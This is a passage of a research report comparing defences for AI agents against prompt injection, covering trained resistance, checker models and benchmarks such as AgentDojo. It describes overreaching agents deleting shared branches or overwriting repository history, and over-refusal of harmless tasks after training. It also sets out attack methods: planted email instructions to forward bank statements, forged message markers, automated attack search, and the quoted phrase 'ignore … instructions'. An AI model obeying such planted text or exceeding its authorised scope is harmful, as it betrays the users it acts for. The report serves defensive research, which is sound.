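# Securing AI agents and generative-AI systems: the competing approaches compared

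## What AI agents are and how they are attacked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. A language model by itself only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a token). Connected to tools, it can answer mail, book a hotel, pay a bill or change a program, often with the permissions of the person it works for. It also reads web pages, messages and documents that strangers can write. A stranger who plants an instruction in that material may get the agent to leak a file or make a payment. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by doing more than anyone authorised. Security researchers, AI companies and standards bodies have proposed different remedies, and they disagree about which one to rely on most.

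### The agent loop

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, use a small office task as an illustration: a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email from Alice and draft a reply. The model cannot open a mailbox. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does that on its behalf, and the two take turns:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools.
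2. The model reads the prompt and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it asks for the most recent email whose sender is Alice.
3. The harness runs the tool call against the mailbox and collects the result.
4. The harness appends the text of the email to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The model produces another tool call, such as saving a draft, or a closing message to the user, which ends the loop.

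*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the same cycle, with optional steps in which the agent looks up stored documents or writes out its reasoning before the next call. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also works this way, adding its reasoning and tool calls to the prompt for the next round. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

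ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a model that does the reasoning and a harness, the software that carries out the model's requests, that does nearly everything else, including running commands, managing permissions and deciding when the loop ends. To secure the agent, a defender can therefore change the model or change only the harness. Whenever the user follows up, the harness also sends the history of earlier turns, including old tool results. A hostile sentence that the agent read at the start of a session can still be in the prompt much later, unless the harness has trimmed it.

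A generative system that only answers questions can do harm in fewer ways than an agent can. It can mislead its reader or reveal confidential information from its prompt, but its output is text, and a person normally has to act on that text before it has any further effect. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that a reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent working in a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. Their definition of an agentic system includes human oversight that happens much less often than the agent acts. Infrequent oversight is much of the reason to use an agent, since a person who approved every step would save little time.

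### Instructions and data in one stream

The weak point in the loop is step 4, where the email enters the same prompt as the user's request. Developers mark off the parts of a prompt with separators, but Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes the whole prompt as one sequence, and text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside a language model, "only ever 'next token'". He doubts that engineers will ever find as complete a fix for prompt injection as they did for SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

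Prompt injection attacks exploit this. In the direct form, the attacker types the hostile instruction into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the agent will read while working, and needs no access to the agent. In David C's example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that such an attack on an office assistant may work without any direct input from the user. The planted text is often invisible to people. Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues collected, 27 study payloads that a human reader would miss.

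Suppose Alice's email contains, below the ordinary message, an instruction to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address. Alice may have written the instruction herself, or someone may have taken over her account. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails and it ends up sharing bank statements.

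The harness fetches the email, as it should, and appends it to the prompt. If the model treats the planted order as part of its task, its next two tool calls search for the bank statement and then send it. The original task required only reading one email and saving one draft, but each call is well formed and uses a tool that the user has granted. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy: it has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority tricks it into acting for them. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises builders to assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

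### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has given users a simple test for when an agent is open to this kind of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
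- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The email assistant has all three capabilities, since its mailbox holds the bank statement, anyone can write to that mailbox, and the assistant can send mail. The third capability is easy to overlook in other systems, because data can also leave through a request to a web service, an image that the system loads, or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products against which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, and observes that the vendors mostly fixed them by blocking the ways to send data out. The model could still obey the planted text after these fixes, but it could no longer send the data to the attacker.

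He advises people who assemble their own tools never to combine all three. The test is useful partly because people can apply it without judging how well a particular model resists attack. It covers only data theft, though. An attacker who wants to delete files or book an expensive hotel needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and can act, even if it holds no secrets.

### Hijacked and overreaching agents

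An assistant that forwards the bank statement is a hijacked agent: an outside party has steered it against its user. An overreaching agent exceeds its authorised scope without anyone telling it to. Given an innocent email from Alice, an overreaching assistant might send a reply when the user had asked for a draft, or search the rest of the mailbox for background and quote a confidential message to her. The taxonomy by Syed and colleagues includes similar failures, such as an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old", or one that sends spam to maximise email responses. These examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents, but they show why the two problems need separate names. A filter that looks for hostile text can't catch overreach, because there is no hostile text to find, but a rule that forbids sending mail during a drafting task works against both problems.

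Much of the research covers only hijacking. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, assume that the developer's and user's prompts are trustworthy and that the attacker controls part of the environment. They also describe a case that falls between the two categories. A developer asks a coding agent to investigate a bug report and propose a fix. The report, written by a stranger, includes instructions to download and run a script to reproduce the bug. Running it seems a reasonable part of the task, and human developers fall for the same trick. Whether the agent has been hijacked or has misjudged the limits of its task depends on what the developer would have allowed, but the developer never specified this.

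### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The usual measure of danger is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that a 2025 attack on ChatGPT worked 50% of the time in testing, a figure for one attack paired with one user request. A rate over test cases averages across many tasks and goals, so 5% may mean that attacks always succeed in a few cases or that they occasionally succeed in all of them. The difference matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 64% for p = 5% and k = 20.

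Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence switched on. It has to be reported with any attack success rate, because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, is the most common test environment in this literature. It simulates four settings, each with working tools and invented data. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal from the same setting, which gives 629 test cases.

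| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

In a typical AgentDojo test, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address. AgentDojo places the attacker's text where it could realistically appear, such as in the body of an email the agent has to read. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker got the email or the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

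Their 2024 scores are out of date, but one finding still helps in interpreting newer ones. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo lets researchers check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task and seeing whether it can complete it. The same paper counts over 900 task pairings, more than in AgentDojo's first version. Researchers still rely on the environment, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

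The AgentDojo benchmark has known gaps. Xiang and colleagues say that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions midway, which makes defences that fix the plan in advance look better than they are. The attacker's goal is also usually a conspicuous extra action, whereas a real thief might change the amount of a payment the agent was already going to make from $100 to $1,000.

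Their most serious complaint concerns the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against a modified one, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could plug in new attacks. They also proposed counting a test case as lost if any attack from a collection succeeds, but this is still a weaker test than facing someone who writes new text to beat the specific defence. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to improve the hostile text, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates. A good AgentDojo score against fixed attacks is best read as an upper limit on how well a defence will do.

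### How common planted instructions are

Laboratory rates do not measure how many people attempt these attacks. In April 2026 Google published a sweep of the public web for planted instructions, using Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. The team first searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore … instructions". Many of the hits were articles about prompt injection, so the team used Google's Gemini model to filter out suspicious text that was part of a page's own subject. People then reviewed the remaining hits.

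Most of the genuine finds were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, guidance on how to summarise the page, or attempts to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never stops loading. A smaller group was malicious. Some tried to steal data, though one of these was visibly an experiment by the site's owner. Others contained commands to delete all the files on the reader's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

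That is evidence of growing interest, though the level of skill is low. Google published the percentage without the counts behind it, the method misses unusual wording, and the archive leaves out private email, where Alice's message would be, and most social media. The figure also covers only planted instructions, so it doesn't show how many agents obeyed them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers the study alongside one by the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took that as a sign of organised tooling.

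### Six places to put the defence

Proposals for protecting agents fall into six groups, according to where the defence sits. Model developers can train the model to follow its user and ignore instructions in the content it reads. Builders can add a checker model, which is a classifier or second language model that screens what the agent reads or does. They can also set fixed rules outside the model for which actions and data flows are allowed, and have ordinary software check every tool call against them. A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and system functions that the agent's programs can reach, whatever the model outputs. Identity and delegation schemes give the agent its own credentials, with narrow and traceable authority, instead of its user's full access. Runtime monitoring records and analyses what the agent does, so that people or software can stop it and investigate.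 Builders can combine these defences, which security engineers call defence in depth, and most of the disagreement is over which to rely on when the others fail.

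## Training the model to ignore hostile instructions

The model that drafts a reply to Alice reads everything relevant to the attack: the user's request, the genuine part of her email and the planted order to forward a bank statement. AI developers argue that this makes the model the natural place for the main defence. A rule against forwarding would stop the theft, but also stop the user from forwarding documents when they want to. A model that could reliably tell its user's wishes from planted text would ignore the order and draft the reply using the rest of the email. It would also protect every application built on it, including those whose builders gave no thought to security.

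Developers try to make a model ignore hostile instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. The methods differ in which examples they use, whether the model learns to imitate a reference answer or is rewarded for its own, and how they define the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

### Ranking instructions by their source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges. Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, ranks text by its source. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message and then the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car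 for $1.

To teach the first kind of behaviour, the team split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they usually trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. They also trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the target model. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the collected examples, first by having it imitate the desired answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's preferences. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which the training data left out, rose by more than 30%. But the model sometimes refused harmless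 requests.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as a conflict. This rule gives the right result for the planted order in Alice's email, but it would give the wrong one if the user had said "do whatever Alice asks". To handle both cases, a model has to judge what the user meant.

The ranking also depends on the harness. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that once the harness labels text as privileged, the model's training gives that text more influence. If a harness pasted Alice's email into the user's message, the training would give the email more influence and so work against the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a finer, five-level ranking and a loss that reflects how severe a violation is.

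### Separating instructions from data

An attacker can also forge the labels, for instance by writing a fake end to the email followed by a fake request from the user. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an idea from databases, where programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. In StruQ, short for structured queries, a front end puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate parts of the prompt, marks the parts with reserved tokens, and deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens.

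The model still has to learn what the markers mean. The team started from a standard set of instructions with reference answers and left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added a second instruction, taken from another example, to the data. In the remaining quarter, they put a fake answer and imitation markers before the second instruction, to suggest that the first task was over. Examples without a data part stayed as they were. The target was always the answer to the original instruction, and the loss was the standard one for imitation:

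loss = −log p(good answer | prompt)

Training reduces this loss by making the good answer more probable. There is no separate reward.

The team tested two models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 208 text-processing tasks, using an injected instruction to print "Hacked!". After training, hand-written attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases, and the training caused little or no loss in answer quality. Automated attacks succeeded much more often. One such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that triggers the attacker's answer. The training reduced GCG's success rate on the Llama model only from 97% to 58%.

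### Training on good and bad answers

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced this weakness to the training loss. A language model can produce a huge number of answers, so making the good one more probable does little to make the attacker's preferred answer less probable. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, raising the probability of the good one and lowering that of the bad one. In one example, the developer asks for a Python function, the data describes a test for prime numbers, and an attacker has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The good answer is the function and the bad answer is "No, dinosaurs are extinct". A program can build such pairs by joining existing examples, so nobody has to label them by hand.

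SecAlign uses a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β, set to 0.1, scales the comparison between p and p₀. The loss shrinks as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one, and the comparison with p₀ discourages large changes from the model's original behaviour.

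On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest attack in the study succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 45% after StruQ's training, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers did not fall. However, these tests involved only single answers, with no tools or multi-step tasks. *SecPO* (2026) replaced DPO with a different loss and had mixed results in tests on a later Llama model. GCG's success rate fell from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the rate for another attack that exploits the model's internals rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

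### Reinforcement learning against an automated attacker

In theory, adversarial training should look for the worst attack on the current model at every step. SecAlign instead used simple attacks prepared in advance, because existing search methods were too slow to run during training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put a live attacker into the training of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini:

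1. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that can grade the answer.
2. An attacker model without safety restrictions writes a message for the blank, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees the grade and revises the message until it stops or uses up its budget.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final version several times, and the program grades each answer.
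4. Training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

The team did not use a language model as the grader because GPT-5-Mini might learn to fool it. They also included harmless tasks that looked forbidden and counted refusals on them as failures, so that the model could not score well by refusing whenever it saw a password.

After the training, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training also slightly reduced performance on some tasks that involve no attack. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

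### Results for commercial models

Published figures for commercial models are harder to interpret, because a product may combine training with other safeguards. Anthropic gives the most detail, in the system cards that accompany its models. VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results with and without safeguards. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection was the area of agent safety that improved most over Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, the main test in that card uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the result for browser agents.

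| Model and setting | Attempts | Other safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 1 / 15 | Unclear | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 1 / 15 | Unclear | 0.2% / 2.0% |
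| Opus 5, browser (129 scenarios) | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |

In the table, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed when it controlled a screen, which shows how much the setting matters. The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from training. Even if each of the 129 scenarios counted as one independent trial, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

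OpenAI's figures are less detailed than Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat's comparison of system cards, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score, for known attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Guo and colleagues report that their version of GPT-5-Mini reached the maximum score on an internal test of agents, which also used fixed attacks. Neither result can be compared directly with Anthropic's.

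### Why more training attacks can produce a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a larger collection of successful attacks helps more. It used two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith (2026). Both use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which earns a reward when its planted text hijacks the target. The researchers ran each tool against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

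The team then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward of 1 if it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks absent from training. One used fixed text that imitated the markers between messages, and the other two revised their text over up to about 250 attempts per task. The most effective of the three attacks succeeded in 47.5% of the tasks against the model trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

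The researchers repeated the comparison with imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and with Llama-8B instead of Qwen3-4B. They also tested a third collection, from their own attack tool. The table gives the worst result in each case, with the number of tasks out of 40 in brackets.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
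| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* correctly reports that the tool with more working attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. However, the difference was only one or two tasks in two of those three, and large in the other. The results support the claim that a bigger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they are too limited to show that it usually gives a worse one.

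He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep collecting rewards by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety by measuring differences in the text, but RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick but may remain vulnerable to others.

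To check this, He and colleagues used language models to describe the technique behind each attack and to score, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques in a collection explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stalled or fell after the early rounds, and that of PIPETTE's own tool reached about 0.60. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled tasks. For these reasons, the researchers don't claim that lack of variety explains the whole gap.

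### PIPETTE's remedy

PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training. Its attack tool keeps a running catalogue of techniques and earns an extra reward for novelty:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well the catalogue explains the attack)

An attack scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so strange text that fails gets no reward. The tool rebuilds the catalogue every 25 training steps so that it can't collect the bonus repeatedly for the same discovery. With this reward, it found 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. It also gave the best defence in all four comparisons, and the large number of attacks did no harm when they were varied.

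Models trained to resist injections can also learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the user's task along with the attack. Imitation training on PIPETTE's attacks, for example, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to 29.90%. PIPETTE therefore trains the model to check in its written reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. With Alice's email, the model should notice the instruction to forward the bank statement, decline to search for that statement, and still use her message to write the draft.

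A reward for the whole task can't show the model which of its words went wrong, so PIPETTE also scores each token:

token score = log [ p(token | told to ignore the planted text) / p(token | told to obey it) ]

A positive score means that the token is more typical of a model that ignores the attack. The training program can calculate this score because it has the exact location of the planted text, which the finished agent won't have.

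Training cut the average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. He and colleagues also compared the training with PromptGuard, a separate model that screens tool results. The table gives the figures for Qwen3-4B, including those for ChatInject, the attack that imitates message markers.

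| Measure | No defence | PromptGuard | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatInject: attack success rate | 46.19% | 0.24% | 1.43% |
| ChatInject: user tasks completed | 31.90% | 16.19% | 58.10% |
| Average of five attacks: attack success rate | 33.29% | 10.29% | 0.48% |
| No attack: user tasks completed | 61.86% | 63.92% | 64.95% |

PromptGuard was slightly better at stopping ChatInject, but in this set-up it discarded any flagged document entirely, including the information the agent needed. This loss appeared only under attack, and the two defences scored almost the same on ordinary tasks.

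The attacks that kept rewriting their text mostly did better against PIPETTE. They succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the attack and which of three models it faced, compared with up to 92.5% against the weakest model with only its original training. The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots. The test was mild in other respects, because the attacker was a model of only 4 billion parameters and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, which made it weaker than a fully adaptive attacker. PIPETTE also went through only one round of attack and retraining, which can't reveal weaknesses the retraining introduces. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same gains would appear in the biggest commercial models.

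### The lack of a guarantee

The main objection to relying on training is that it only makes a model less likely to follow hostile instructions. A database that receives a command and its data separately will not run the data as a command, whatever the data contains. StruQ copied that design, but its model had only learned to treat the data differently, and an automated search could still find text that got past this training. Training lowers the average loss on attacks that the developers thought of or their tools discovered, but an attacker can look for others. *PISmith* reports an 87% attack success rate at the first attempt against a model trained with an improved form of SecAlign.

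Some harmful text also contains no instruction that the model could ignore. If Alice's email gives a false account number for a payment the user wants to make, the model needs that number to make the payment and may be unable to detect that it is wrong. Overreach is another gap because these methods mostly teach a model what to do when instructions conflict. PIPETTE's second check might stop an assistant from sending an email when the user asked for a draft, but He and colleagues tested it only against planted instructions.

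Developers largely accept that training cannot guarantee protection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers argue that a stronger model leaves fewer attacks for other defences to stop, and that they can retrain it as new attacks appear. They also add other safeguards, which reduced the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in Anthropic's browser tests. Their argument depends on how well those safeguards work, and in the screen-control test of Opus 4.6, more than half of the attacks still succeeded by the 200th attempt with safeguards in place.

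## Using a second model to screen inputs and actions

Training doesn't stop every attack, so many builders add a checker model to screen what the agent reads, plans or does. A checker works with almost any agent, including one built on a commercial model that the builder can't retrain. When new attacks appear, the builder can update the checker without changing the agent. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 22 plug into an existing agent from outside, and 18 rely on an additional language model.

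A checker can also judge meaning, which fixed rules can't do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have wanted to delete only the local copies. A model that reads the request alongside the command can try to work out which the user meant.

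### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A trained classifier is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples of harmless and hostile text. It gives each text a score, and the builder sets the threshold above which the text counts as an attack. A well-known example is PromptGuard 2, which Meta released in 2025. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, report that the larger of its two versions, with 86 million parameters, checks 512 tokens in 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, while the smaller takes 19 milliseconds. The first PromptGuard was designed to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to detecting explicit tricks, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions.

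A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions for the check. It can compare the user's request with the agent's behaviour, and the builder can update it by editing the instructions. However, it is slower and more expensive than a small classifier, and its error rates depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four sets of instructions with the same judge. With the set that caught the fewest indirect injections, the judge detected 11% of them and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless text. With the set that caught the most, it detected 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

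### What the checker sees and what happens after a flag

Two documented systems cover all three positions for a checker. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source framework, combines PromptGuard 2 with AlignmentCheck, a judge that follows the agent's reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for user approval. In this mode, a probe screens tool results, and a language-model judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, screens proposed actions.

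| Position and checker | What it sees | What it returns | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content: PromptGuard 2 | The text of a tool result | A score | The harness drops the text |
| Incoming content: auto mode's probe | The text of a tool result | A flag on suspicious text | The agent receives the text with a warning |
| Plan or reasoning: AlignmentCheck | The user's goal and the agent's reasoning and actions so far | A verdict on whether the agent has left the goal | The harness stops the run |
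| Proposed action: auto mode's classifier | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Allow, or block with a reason | The agent looks for another way, and the user steps in after repeated blocks |

Dropping the text is the safest response to Alice's email, but it also discards the most useful content. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up for PromptGuard 2 in which the harness replaces the whole of a flagged tool result with a notice that the data was omitted. The bank statement stays where it is, but the assistant has nothing to summarise. This is how PromptGuard reduced the number of completed tasks in the comparison by He and colleagues. Auto mode's probe leaves the email in place and adds a warning telling the agent to return to the user's request. The agent can still write the draft, but the outcome again depends on the model that the attacker is trying to hijack.

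AlignmentCheck doesn't need to recognise the planted order. If the assistant starts reasoning about how to find a bank statement, the judge should notice that neither a summary nor a draft requires one. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that reads a poisoned review page and begins to summarise the user's chat history for a stranger. AlignmentCheck stops the run before the agent sends anything, but the user also loses the travel plan.

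A checker on actions comes last, just before the harness runs a tool call. Auto mode works as follows:

1. Tools that only read or search run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier's first stage. It answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
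3. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage considers the same input again, with step-by-step reasoning, and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The last step needs a person, but some runs have no one present. In the unattended command-line mode, Claude Code ends the process instead. A scheduled run on Anthropic's servers waits until someone opens the session and answers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

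An email assistant built on the same plan would search for the bank statement without a check, since a search changes nothing, but the classifier would check the call to forward it to an outside address. The user asked for a summary and a draft, so the classifier should block the call, and the assistant could then finish the draft. The same check should stop an overreaching assistant from sending a reply when the user wanted only a draft. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for overreach and honest mistakes, using examples from its own tests.

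### Missed attacks against blocked work

Any checker makes two kinds of error, letting dangerous things through and blocking harmless ones, and a stricter setting reduces the first by increasing the second. With a scoring classifier, the builder adjusts the threshold. In auto mode, the second stage has a similar effect. It reviews only what the first stage flagged, so it can release harmless actions but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic published both error rates with and without it:

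| Setting | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked from 850 to 40 out of 10,000, but it would increase the number of dangerous actions missed from 66 to 170 out of 1,000. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because auto mode is meant to let the agent work without interruptions. For high-stakes infrastructure, Anthropic recommends careful human review.

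The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 dangerous actions. With about nine misses in 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In a larger test of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the two stages missed 5.7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared repository. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

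### Independent tests of input checkers

Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the larger PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of English-language attacks while flagging 1% of harmless text. That test used a private set of direct attacks, not instructions hidden in an agent's tool results. To test agents, they applied LlamaFirewall to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. PromptGuard 2 lowered the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while utility fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. AlignmentCheck alone lowered the attack success rate to 2.9%. Using both lowered it to 1.8% but reduced utility to 42.7%.

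These runs used only one style of attack, with fixed wording. A flag at any point counted as a successful defence, so the successes may include flags raised too late to prevent damage.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 classifiers and two judges on the text that agents receive from their tools. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task, without a language model or an attacker, and recorded the results. Liu then planted published attacks and ran the same calls again. Besides AgentDojo, the study used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers. The table shows how many injected texts some of the checkers caught at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of harmless text. The last column gives the share of harmless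 AgentDojo tasks that each would have stopped at its default threshold.

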